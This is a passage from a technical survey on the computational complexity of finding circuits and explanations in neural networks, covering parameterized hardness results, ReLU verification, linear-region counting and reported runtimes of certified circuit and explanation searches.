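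Asking for the smallest circuit can still leave more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} are both faithful and both have minimum size. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no simplicity criterion can favour one circuit over the other unless it already treats the two components differently.

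When either of two components can produce a behaviour, ablating them one at a time doesn't reveal their role, because the remaining one keeps the output the same. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods based on such interventions systematically miss causes that have a duplicate.

Setting a component to 1 when the input is 0 is more informative. According to a circuit, intervening on components outside it changes nothing.

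| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} predicts every result. In general, adding interventions to the test can shrink the set of circuits that pass perfectly but never enlarge it.

The drawback is that the surviving circuit here is the whole network. The same thing happens in the six-component XOR network from earlier, which has five subset-minimal circuits under the ordinary test. Setting any one of v₁ to v₅ to a value it takes on some other input can change the output, so a circuit has to contain all five to predict the results. If we also allow values that never occur in normal operation, the circuit must also include the idle v₆, because setting it to 1 flips the output. Similarly, every candidate circuit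 in *Poking and Editing the Circuits* failed when extreme interventions changed neurons outside it.

Richer interventions therefore change what the circuit explains. They identify which components can affect the behaviour, whereas the ordinary test identifies which components are enough for it. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of editing a model needs the richer test, and may have to accept a much larger circuit.

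### Reporting what the circuits share

Another response is to report only the components that every circuit shares. Each of these is a blocking set of size one, so under a monotone test we can find them by ablating each component once, without listing any circuits. Under any test, if the network still passes without a component, that component is not in every circuit.

All 20 sampled circuits contained the three edges on the IOI path, but by this check those edges do not belong to every circuit. The intersection of a sample of circuits can only shrink as the sample grows, so it tends to overstate what all circuits share. The true intersection may also be too small to explain anything. It is empty in the two-pathway network and when a behaviour needs one component from each of 20 pairs.

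Edges common to most kinds of prompt can be more informative than edges common to all of them. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, the edges common to all five kinds recovered only 13.7% to 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy, and the percentage fell as models grew. Edges common to most kinds recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the idea to the analyst's settings. The method prunes one graph of a model's internal influences in several ways and scores each edge by how often it survives. The edges that survive every pruning form a core about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survive at least one. In a patching experiment on 20 prompts, this core had 57% of the effect of the larger set. The scores reflect only the settings used, so the analyst has to choose those with some care. If each setting prunes more than the one before,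 the core is just the result of the harshest setting.

Even when circuits agree, the components they share may not be specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task in five language models and kept the components that appeared in at least half of them. Under one of their two methods, ablating a task's shared components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the shared components of other tasks. Most of the shared components were large MLP blocks that the model seems to use for nearly everything. Individual neurons were more specific, but the ones that recurred made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

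### Sampling

A researcher could also run a search many times and treat the results as a sample. With a monotone test, greedy deletion in random order can reach every subset-minimal circuit, because some order deletes everything outside that circuit first. But it reaches small circuits more often, so the sample makes them look more common than they are. Suppose a behaviour needs either one component, a, or ten other components together. Greedy deletion returns the ten-component circuit only if it tries deleting a before any of the ten, which happens in one run in eleven on average.

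Sampling can still support limited claims. If 20 independent runs all contain a particular component, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all such runs would. With 1,000 runs, the 86% rises to 99.7%. Both percentages describe what the search tends to return, not the full list of circuits. Large samples also take a lot of compute for language models. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their experiments, which limited them to three runs per condition.

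*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting a set of explanations with a measure of uncertainty. One way to do this is to give each candidate explanation a starting probability and update it as results come in. If {A} and {B} in the two-pathway network start with equal probabilities and we use the ordinary test, their probabilities will stay equal however much data we collect. This is correct because either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour.

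### What to do with a thousand circuits

Some purposes need only one or two circuits. One faithful circuit is enough for someone who wants a smaller model that performs the same task. Two are enough to refute a claim that a particular circuit is the only mechanism, so the second circuit that a listing algorithm finds may be more useful than the next thousand.

A longer list of circuits is more useful for disabling a behaviour, because ablating one circuit's components may leave another circuit intact. With a thousand circuits, we can compute a small set of components that intersects all of them. If the test is monotone, one run with that set ablated shows whether it also intersects every circuit not on the list. If it doesn't, the remaining components contain a new circuit, which we can add to the list before trying again. The list doesn't have to be complete, only varied enough that the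 set we compute from it intersects the unlisted circuits too.

A thousand circuits are too many to read, so they help us understand a model only if they have a short description. The million circuits in the 20-pair network can be described as "one component from each pair", which is more informative than any single circuit. No theorem guarantees that a trained model's circuits can be summarised like this, but the three-edge path in GPT-2 Small is encouraging, because 20 very different circuits all contain at least two of its three edges.

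## Restricting the hardness to a small parameter

A problem can be NP-hard on networks in general but easy when a particular quantity, called the *parameter*, is small. The parameter might be the number of layers, the number of inputs or the size of the circuit being sought. Not every parameter makes the problem easy when it is small, as two NP-complete graph problems illustrate.

### Vertex cover and clique

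In the vertex cover problem, the task is to choose at most k nodes so that every edge touches a chosen node. A short search solves it:

1. Take any edge that touches no chosen node. The cover has to contain one of its two ends.
2. Try one end and then the other, continuing each time with the edges that remain.
3. Abandon a branch once it has used up its k choices.

The search has at most 2ᵏ branches, and each takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. The clique problem is to find k nodes that are all joined to one another. The obvious method tries every set of k nodes, which takes about nᵏ steps in a graph with n nodes, and no known method keeps k out of the exponent of n.

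For a graph with 1,000 nodes and k = 10, 2ᵏ × n is about a million, while nᵏ is 10³⁰. Even checking only the 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten nodes, at a billion per second, would take eight million years. Doubling the number of nodes doubles 2ᵏ × n but multiplies nᵏ by 1,024.

A problem with parameter k is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, as with vertex cover. It is in the larger class *XP* if the running time is polynomial for each fixed k but the exponent may grow with k, as with clique. Theorists have proved that some problems in XP are not in FPT. They have not proved this for clique, so they use a series of classes between FPT and XP, called the *W-hierarchy*.

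*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) defines these classes using the problem of deciding whether a logic circuit can output 1 when exactly k of its inputs are on. The class W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this one for circuits of bounded depth in which every path passes through at most t large gates (those with three or more inputs). Clique is in W[1] because one large AND gate can check that every two chosen nodes are joined. Dominating set, which requires every node to be chosen or next to a chosen node, is in W[2] because checking this takes a large AND of large ORs.

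Clique and dominating set are among the hardest problems in their classes. One can prove that a problem is W[1]-hard by converting clique into it while keeping the new parameter below some function of k. The problem is then not in FPT unless all of W[1] is, which theorists consider unlikely. Some problems are NP-hard even when the parameter is fixed at a value such as 4. These are not even in XP unless P = NP.

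Membership in FPT doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm either. If k is 100, 2ᵏ is about 10³⁰, and many FPT algorithms have an f(k) that grows much faster than 2ᵏ.

### Circuits

The network that encodes cliques, described earlier, has four layers, one input and one output, however large the graph is. Finding a small sufficient circuit is therefore NP-hard even when the depth and the numbers of inputs and outputs are fixed at those values. The size of the circuit, u, is a more useful parameter, because trying every set of u neurons takes about nᵘ tests, which puts the local problem in XP. However, the clique reduction allows a circuit of at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, which depends only on the clique size k, so an algorithm that was FPT in the size of the circuit would make clique FPT as well.

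Adolfi and colleagues went through the other questions in their catalogue in the same way. In each row of this table, the question remains hard even when all the listed quantities are small at once.

| Question | Quantities that do not help | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | depth, inputs, outputs, weights and biases of the network; size, depth and width of the circuit | W[1]-hard |
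| Number of sufficient circuits | the same | #W[1]-hard |
| Circuit ablation | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, number of ablated neurons | W[1]-hard |
| Circuit clamping | the same without inputs | W[1]-hard |
| Circuit patching | the same without inputs | W[2]-hard |
| Necessary circuit | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, size of the set | W[1]-hard |
| Circuit robustness | depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, number of ablated neurons | coW[1]-hard |

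(#W[1] is the counting version of W[1], and coW[1] is the version with "yes" and "no" exchanged.)

The proof for patching uses dominating sets. Each node of the graph has a neuron that outputs 1 on the current input and 0 on the input that supplies the patches. Later layers change the network's output only if every node or one of its neighbours has a patched neuron, so the nodes whose neurons are patched must form a dominating set.

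The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons n, since one can try all 2ⁿ subsets, but this only means that small networks are easy. The same holds for width and depth together, because they bound the number of neurons. The proofs don't settle whether a narrow network of unlimited depth is easier, because the clique network has a vertex neuron for every node of the graph and is therefore wide.

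A more useful parameter in the catalogue is the size of H, the region whose robustness is being checked. To check it for one input, it is enough to ablate every subset of at most k components of H, however large the rest of the network is.

| Components in H | Subsets to test | Time at 1,000 forward passes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20, any number ablated | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 60, at most 3 ablated | 36,050 | 36 seconds |
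| 60, at most 5 ablated | about 6 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60, at most 10 ablated | about 93 billion | 3 years |
| 60, any number ablated | about 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

A researcher who suspects that 20 attention heads back one another up can determine whether they do for a given prompt, but with 60 heads a complete answer is infeasible unless k is small.

Adolfi and colleagues write that the size of H also works as the parameter for the global version, where the output must stay the same on every input. Their proof also needs the number of inputs to be small, and their table leaves open the case without that condition. That case is coNP-hard even if H contains only one neuron. Take a network that computes a logical formula, and add a neuron that always outputs 1 and an output neuron that computes the AND of that constant and the formula. Ablating the constant neuron preserves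 the output on every input exactly when the formula has no solution, which is coNP-hard to decide.

The same exhaustive search can answer other local questions. If a fast heuristic produces a shortlist of 20 components and the rest of the network stays intact, the search can find the smallest subset of the shortlist that preserves the behaviour in about a million forward passes. The result is guaranteed to be the smallest only among subsets of the shortlist. Without a shortlist, there are about 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

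### Decision trees, rule lists and their ensembles

The main positive result for explanations in terms of input features is a general theorem about logic circuits. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues proved it in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) and extended the analysis in a 2025 paper with the same title. The theorem covers the smallest sufficient and contrastive sets for a single prediction, and the smallest combinations of feature values that force a class or rule it out on every input.

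The method has three steps:

1. Convert the model into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. A model that takes a vote also needs a majority gate, which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1.
2. Write the definition of the explanation as a formula in *monadic second-order logic*, which can make statements about "every set of gates" as well as "every gate". A set of gates is consistent if it contains exactly the gates that are on for some input. A set S of features is sufficient if every consistent set that agrees with the given input on S gives the same output.
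3. Apply a general algorithm that finds the smallest sets satisfying such a formula.

The third step is FPT when the parameter is the length of the formula plus the circuit's *rank-width*, a measure of how far a graph's structure is from a tree's. The formula has the same length for every model without majority gates, but each majority gate makes it longer, so the theorem applies only when the number of majority gates is fixed.

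The circuit for a decision tree needs one AND gate for each leaf of the rarer class, and removing those gates leaves a tree. If there are m such leaves, the rank-width is at most 3 × 2ᵐ. In an ensemble, such as a random forest, m is the total over all the trees, and a single majority gate counts the votes. An ensemble of three trees with two such leaves each therefore has a rank-width of at most 192. The decision trees can still be large, because one leaf may lie at the end of hundreds of tests.

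Ordyniak and colleagues also cover decision lists, in which the first applicable if-then rule decides the class, and decision sets, in which any applicable rule overrides a default class. Their original paper included decision graphs that test the features in a fixed order, with the width of the graph as one of the parameters. These are the main results for smallest explanations of a single prediction:

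| Model | Parameter | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | size of the explanation | W[1]-hard, in XP | P |
| Ensemble of trees | number of trees | NP-hard for one tree | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Ensemble of trees | size of the largest tree | coNP-hard at a fixed value | NP-hard at a fixed value |
| Ensemble of trees | number of trees and leaves of the rarer class in each | FPT | FPT |
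| One decision set or list | size of the explanation | coNP-hard at a fixed value | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| Ensemble of sets or lists | number of members and rules in each | FPT | FPT |

For decision sets, the problem remains hard even when the explanation must be small. The smallest possible explanation, the empty set of features, is sufficient exactly when the model gives every input the same class, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

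We can slightly strengthen the first row of the table. De Colnet and Marquis's construction turns minimal hitting sets into a tree's sufficient reasons and preserves their sizes. Finding a hitting set of k elements is W[2]-hard, so finding a sufficient set of k features in a tree is also W[2]-hard. This need not matter in practice, since people rarely want long explanations. A tree with 100 features has about 75 million sets of five features, and each one is quick to check.

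The FPT results are hard to use in practice. General algorithms for this logic usually have an enormous f(k), and random forests often have a hundred or more trees. The theorem mostly does not cover neural networks, because each neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a weighted majority gate does, so a network would need about as many majority gates as it has neurons.

### Listing with a small parameter

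*FPT delay* combines the two approaches in this report. A listing algorithm has FPT delay if the wait before each answer, and before stopping, is at most f(k) times a polynomial in the input size. This requirement is weaker than polynomial delay, but it still allows the list to be exponentially long.

Allowing FPT delay does not make it tractable to enumerate small sufficient circuits. As with polynomial delay, an algorithm that met the bound would decide whether any such circuit exists by the time its first output was due, and that problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by circuit size.

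Ordyniak and colleagues look for one explanation at a time, but for some decision trees we can list explanations with FPT delay. Suppose at most m leaves of a tree disagree with its prediction. As described earlier, the tree then has at most m contrastive reasons, and its sufficient reasons are their minimal hitting sets. Listing these by backtrack search is normally hard, because every chosen feature needs a contrastive reason that no other chosen feature hits. With only m contrastive reasons, we can try every way of assigning them to the chosen features, of which there are at most mᵐ (3,125 for m = 5).

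The small parameter limits the wait for each sufficient reason, but the list can still be long. If the five contrastive reasons contain 20 features each and don't overlap, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sufficient reasons.

### Verifying networks with few inputs

Testing a circuit over a continuous region requires verification, which is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. The number of inputs, d, is a natural parameter to try.

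A ReLU network divides its input space into *linear regions*. Each neuron is either on, meaning that its sum is positive, or off. While no neuron switches, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. The three-input network from the first section has two hidden neurons, A = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and B = relu(x₁ + x₃ − 1), and outputs class 1 when A + B − 1 is at least zero. With real-valued inputs it has four regions:

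| A | B | Final sum |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₃ − 2 |
| on | on | 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3 |

Suppose we want to prove that the network outputs class 0 whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and x₁ is at most 0.4. We can find the largest final sum in each of the four regions with linear programming, a standard fast method for maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. The largest sum over all four regions is 2 × 0.4 + 1 + 1 − 3 = −0.2, so the claim is true.

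The general algorithm lists the regions layer by layer:

1. Each neuron in the first layer switches along a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The n boundaries cut the space into at most about nᵈ cells.
2. Within each cell, the first layer is linear, so each neuron in the second layer again switches along a flat boundary. These boundaries cut the cell into at most about nᵈ smaller cells.
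3. Continue through all the hidden layers.
4. In each final region, use linear programming to check whether the output can leave its bounds.

With L layers, of which the last is the output, the network has L − 1 hidden layers, so the method takes about n^((L−1)d) steps, times a polynomial. For L = 3 and 100 neurons per layer:

| Inputs | n^((L−1)d) | Limit from an exact count of cells |
|---|---|---|
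| d = 2 | 10⁸ | 26 million |
| d = 10 | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The last column uses the exact maximum number of cells that 100 flat boundaries can produce. At 1,000 linear programs per second, 26 million regions take about seven hours, while 4 × 10²⁶ would take more than 10¹⁶ years.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with L layers ever has a positive output is W[L − 1]-hard in d, so the dependence on d is not just a weakness of this algorithm. Each extra layer moves the result up a level in the W hierarchy. Approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is just as hard. Barceló and colleagues had already used parameterized classes to prove that some questions about predictions are harder for deeper networks, a difference that labels such as "NP-complete" don't show.

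The proof starts from a version of the clique problem in which each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The earlier proof of coNP-hardness used one input per node of a graph. This one can use only one input per colour, so each input has to encode the chosen node as a number.

1. Give the nodes numbers for which all pairwise sums are different, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. With three colours, the red nodes might be 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21.
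2. Let the network add 1 to its output for each input that is exactly the number of a node of the right colour, and less for other values.
3. For each pair of colours, let it add 1 if the sum of the two inputs matches an edge. If red 2 is joined to green 4, a sum of 6 earns the point, and no other red and green pair has that sum.
4. The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has such a clique, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For three colours, the two cases are 6 and at most 5.

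Limiting the number of inputs without limiting the depth doesn't remove the hardness either. Even with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the network can have any number of layers.

Froese and colleagues also conclude that listing regions is essentially optimal, since no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d for a fixed number of layers. That conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer-checked 3SAT algorithm described earlier refuted in October 2026, a month after their revision.

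The W-hardness results do not depend on that hypothesis, only on the weaker assumption that W[1] is not contained in FPT. But W-hardness alone would allow a running time of about n^√d, which for 100 inputs means n¹⁰ instead of n¹⁰⁰. Ruling that out takes a different assumption, for instance that no algorithm finds cliques of k nodes in about n^√k steps. The reduction uses one input per colour, so a verifier that runs in about n^√d steps would give such an algorithm. No algorithm for clique that fast is known, so brute-force listing may still be close to optimal.

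Some questions about ReLU networks become easier when the input dimension d is small. One is whether a single layer is *injective*, meaning that different inputs always give different activations. An earlier method for deciding this took about mᵈ steps for m neurons. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues instead search for a region where the active neurons do not determine the input, building up the set of active neurons one at a time. A geometric theorem limits the candidates to at most d + 1 at each step, and d steps are enough, so there are at most about (d + 1)ᵈ cases, whatever the width. With d = 10 and 1,000 neurons, this is 26 billion instead of 10³⁰. The 2026 paper proves that the problem is W-hard in d once there is a second hidden layer, so the advantage is specific to shallow networks.

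### Counting the regions

The worst-case formula gives only an upper limit. A particular network may have far fewer regions, but finding the exact number is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Two count patterns of active neurons, and the other four depend only on the function that the network computes. In one example, a network with six hidden neurons has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition.

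Counting the regions is #P-hard under all six definitions for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions based on the function. The proof encodes a logical formula in a network whose output is zero everywhere except close to the formula's solutions. If the formula has no solution, the whole space is a single region. With three or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions to within an exponential factor is NP-hard.

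Listing the regions avoids this obstacle. Stargalla and colleagues cite several algorithms that start in one region and repeatedly cross boundaries into neighbouring ones. Finding the neighbours of a region takes polynomial time, so an algorithm that outputs each region as it processes it has polynomial delay, although it must store all the regions found. A verifier built this way takes time proportional to the actual number of regions and can stop at the first violation.

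The same paper proves that deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same real-valued function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is coNP-complete with two or more. With one hidden layer, each neuron bends the function along its own boundary, so we only need to check that the two networks' bends match along each boundary and that their outputs agree at a few sample points. We can therefore quickly test whether a circuit in such a network reproduces the model's output exactly on every real-valued input. However, few useful circuits would pass, since ablation almost always changes the output slightly, and allowing a tolerance over a bounded region makes verification coNP-hard again.

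### Random noise in the weights

The networks in hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights. If the hardness depended on exact coincidences among those weights, a little random noise would remove it, and it might not apply to trained networks, whose weights are never so precisely arranged. *Smoothed analysis* tests this idea by letting an adversary choose a network, adding random noise to every weight, and averaging the algorithm's running time over the noise. This approach explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is slow in the worst case.

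Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron and weights between −1 and 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to their parameters. The paper proves that no exact verifier has a polynomial average running time on every network with this noise added, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

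The proof makes the answer too clear-cut for the noise to change.

1. Take a formula with m clauses of three variables or negated variables each. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90%.
2. Build a network with four ReLU neurons per clause whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second.
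3. Ask whether the output can exceed the midpoint, 19m/60. In both cases the maximum is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, away from it.
4. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases. Together, their noise shifts the output by less than 0.01m on average, so the answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8).

A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem. Each hard network is surrounded by others, almost all of which would settle that problem just as well, so the hard networks are not isolated points in the space of possible weights. Soltanalian adds that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training might never reach those parts of the space, and the theorem covers only this amount of noise.

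### Which parameters are small in trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that experimenters test which parameters stay small in practice, and that theorists then study those. Existing measurements give little reason to think that the parameters already covered by theorems stay small.

Real networks have small depth (GPT-2 Small has only 12 blocks), but this doesn't make the problem tractable. In theory, small circuit size doesn't either, and circuits aren't small in practice. The circuit for the prompt about the years of a war had 68 edges, and those that Chen and colleagues found for indirect object identification had more than a thousand. Even an algorithm that took only 2ᵏ steps for a circuit with k edges would need about 3 × 10²⁰ steps for 68 edges.

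The size of an explanation varies with the kind of data. For any model with binary features, we can find a smallest contrastive set by flipping each feature alone, then each pair, and so on, running the model once for each set. With 784 features, checking all sets of three takes about 80 million runs. But the contrastive reasons that Izza and Marques-Silva listed for handwritten digits averaged 186 pixels, which is far too many for this method.

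The number of inputs is often small for tables of data and large for images and text. Froese and colleagues note that researchers often assume that high-dimensional data lies near a surface of much lower dimension. Even if this assumption is correct, the theorem would not apply directly, because d is the number of inputs to the network, and a curved surface of low dimension can still extend into all 784 dimensions of an image.

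A researcher can make d small by restricting the inputs under study. If the inputs lie in a flat two-dimensional slice, such as all blends of three images, the first layer can absorb the blending, leaving a network with two inputs. Testing a circuit on that slice means verifying the full network joined to its copy, which doubles the width. For three layers of 100 neurons, this raises the limit on the number of regions from 10⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁹. The result applies to all blends of the three images, but not to other images.

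For small regions around an input, a better parameter may be the number of neurons that can switch on or off there. A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the region adds no boundaries, so if only s neurons can switch, there are at most 2ˢ patterns to check, however many inputs the network has. That is about a million patterns for 20 neurons and about 10¹⁸ for 60. Simple bounds on each neuron's sum give an upper limit on s before the search starts. Choosing a smaller region can keep s small, but the test then proves less about the circuit. In the worst case even a tiny region does not help, because the proof of coNP-hardness makes all the neurons switch at a point inside it.

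## Running times reported in practice

The running time of a search is roughly the number of tests multiplied by the time each test takes. Results such as "n tests for a greedy pass" give only the number of tests, but the time per test can vary more than ten-thousandfold. Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy deletion twice on a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, trying to delete each of 72 image filters in turn. When each test meant running the network on a few photographs, the search took 0.23 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per test. When each test meant proving that the circuit stayed faithful throughout a region of images, the search took 2,971 seconds, or about 41 seconds per test.

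A faster system has to run fewer tests or use less computation on each one. Researchers have done both, but on larger networks they have usually had to weaken the guarantee.

### Checking two copies of a network at once

To certify a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join it to the full network, give both the same input, and have a verifier bound the difference between their outputs. Bounding each output separately would be simpler but much less precise. For example, the three-input network from the first section has hidden neurons A and B, and the circuit {A} ablates B to zero. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.9 and 1, and x₃ between 0 and 0.1. The full network's final sum, A + B − 1, then lies between −0.2 and 0.1, and the circuit's sum, A − 1, lies between −0.2 and 0. These ranges alone allow a difference of up to 0.3. But because both networks receive the same input, A has the same value in each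 and cancels, so the difference is B, which is at most 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.2, only the joint check proves the circuit faithful.

Testing a circuit against a whole region of patched values involves running the circuit on one fixed image and a full copy of the network on every image in the region. Each component outside the circuit takes its value from the full copy. To vary the input and the patched values together, Hadad and colleagues use three copies of the network: one supplies the patched values, one gives the reference output, and one is the circuit. The query then covers about three times as many neurons as the original network.

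Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts each query with a quick estimate. It encloses the output of every neuron between two straight-line bounds and carries these through to the final layer. If the resulting range is too wide to prove the statement, the verifier picks a neuron that could be either on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds each one again. The number of cases can double with every split, so practical verifiers stop at a time limit, here 45 seconds per query. A query that times out proves nothing, so a search for a certified circuit has to keep the component in question, which makes the circuit larger but keeps it sound.

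### Certified circuits and sampled ones

Hadad and colleagues used four small networks. Besides CIFAR-10, the tasks were recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and guiding a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to work for a batch of three images, and the certified version also had to work for every image within a small distance of them.

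| Task | Components | Sampled: time, size | Sampled circuits proven robust | Certified: time, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s, 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s, 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 s, 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s, 29.6 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.31 s, 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s, 15.8 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s, 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s, 6.8 |

All the certified circuits were robust by construction. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, and on MNIST they contained nearly all of the sampled circuits' neurons, plus about four others. The average time for a certified test ranged from 18 to 41 seconds.

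The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampling search tested circuits only on the three original images. A search could also follow the network's gradients for a few steps to look for a nearby image on which the circuit fails. This would take a handful of extra passes per test and would probably catch many of the fragile circuits. Hadad and colleagues did not try this, so their table does not show how much of the improvement requires a proof.

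The comparison for patched values covered three searches. Two replaced the missing components with zeros or averages, and the third certified the circuit for every set of values that arises in a region.

| Task | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: robust | Certified: time, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 5,409 s, 65.6 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 2,907 s, 34.3 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 715 s, 17.0 |
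| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 176 s, 5.4 |

The robustness percentages leave out batches for which the final check timed out. This hardly matters in the first table, where at most 5% of batches timed out, but in the second table 31% of the CIFAR-10 batches did, so the true figure for zero patching on CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from 32% to 63%. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so the proof shows little more than that the network behaves similarly without the other six or so.

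The size of the region has a similar effect. On MNIST, when each pixel could vary by 0.005, certified circuits averaged 14.5 of the 34 neurons and the search took 677 seconds. At 0.05, they averaged 28.8 neurons, the search took 1,700 seconds, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. Robustness also depended on the test used. The main experiments required the correct class's score to stay within a fixed tolerance, and 19.2% of the sampled MNIST circuits met that requirement. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the circuit keep at least half of the winning class's original lead over the runner-up, 73% were robust.

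### Cheaper tests from a smaller network

Explanations based on input features need more tests than these circuits do. A greedy pass over an image of a handwritten digit tests each of its 784 pixels. Each test is a verification query that checks whether the prediction can change when that pixel is allowed to vary along with those already freed. As with the certified circuits, the guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen distance.

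Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, lower the price of a query by shrinking the network first:

1. Remove a group of neurons from a layer. Replace each bias in the next layer with a range wide enough to cover anything the removed neurons could have contributed.
2. Verify the smaller network, whose class scores are now ranges. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least the highest possible score of every other class, the full network's prediction is safe too, and the pixel can vary.
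3. If the ranges overlap, take an input on which the small network fails and run the full network on it. If the prediction really changes, the pixel has to stay fixed.
4. Otherwise, the failure came from the shrinking. Restore some neurons and try again.

The method starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time. For the traffic-sign network, a query took 1.9 seconds on average at 10% of full size and 15.7 seconds at 90%. Most pixels needed only the coarser networks, so the saving outweighed the extra queries:

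| Task | Full network only | With shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

This speed-up preserves the guarantee, because the method processes the pixels in the same order as the ordinary greedy pass and arrives at the same subset-minimal explanation. It also gives smaller explanations when stopped early. After 100 seconds on a digit, they averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary method.

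Bassan and colleagues also tested two methods that use sampling instead of proof. Anchors took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient, and only 3% on CIFAR-10. SIS took 323 seconds per digit, longer than the verified search, and 22% of its explanations were sufficient. Sampling is not always faster than proof, because a sampling method can run a very large number of quick tests.

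### Reusing work between tests

Successive queries in a greedy pass are nearly identical, because each adds only one pixel to those that may vary. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use this in a system called FaVeX. It combines three techniques:

- It starts with a binary search that tries to free whole blocks of pixels at once. After the first failure on a single pixel, it goes through the rest one by one.
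- When the verifier has split a query into cases, the next query starts from the same splits.
- To look for a counterexample, FaVeX begins at the input that came closest to changing the prediction last time and varies only the new pixel.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, binary search alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing the splits reduced this to 275 seconds, narrowing the search for counterexamples reduced it to 55, and switching to single pixels reduced it to 30. The first two of these changes make each test faster, while the last reduces the number of tests. All four versions produced explanations of the same size.

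The largest network in the study has 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. Reusing splits helped little on this network, because a split that settles one query in a network that large rarely settles the next. Binary search was slower than testing pixels one at a time, because the explanations were large and most blocks of pixels failed the test. Izza and Marques-Silva had the same difficulty with explanations of 186 pixels.

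Timeouts were a more serious problem. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, an ordinary greedy pass over a digit took about four hours and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. Every one of those pixels stayed in the explanation because the verifier timed out, not because it found a counterexample.

De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition of an explanation. When a query times out, they label the pixel "unknown" but still let it vary in later queries. Those queries cover a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find, and finding one is usually quicker than waiting for the time limit. The average time fell to 74 minutes. The explanations had about 457 pixels, 207 with a counterexample and the rest unknown.

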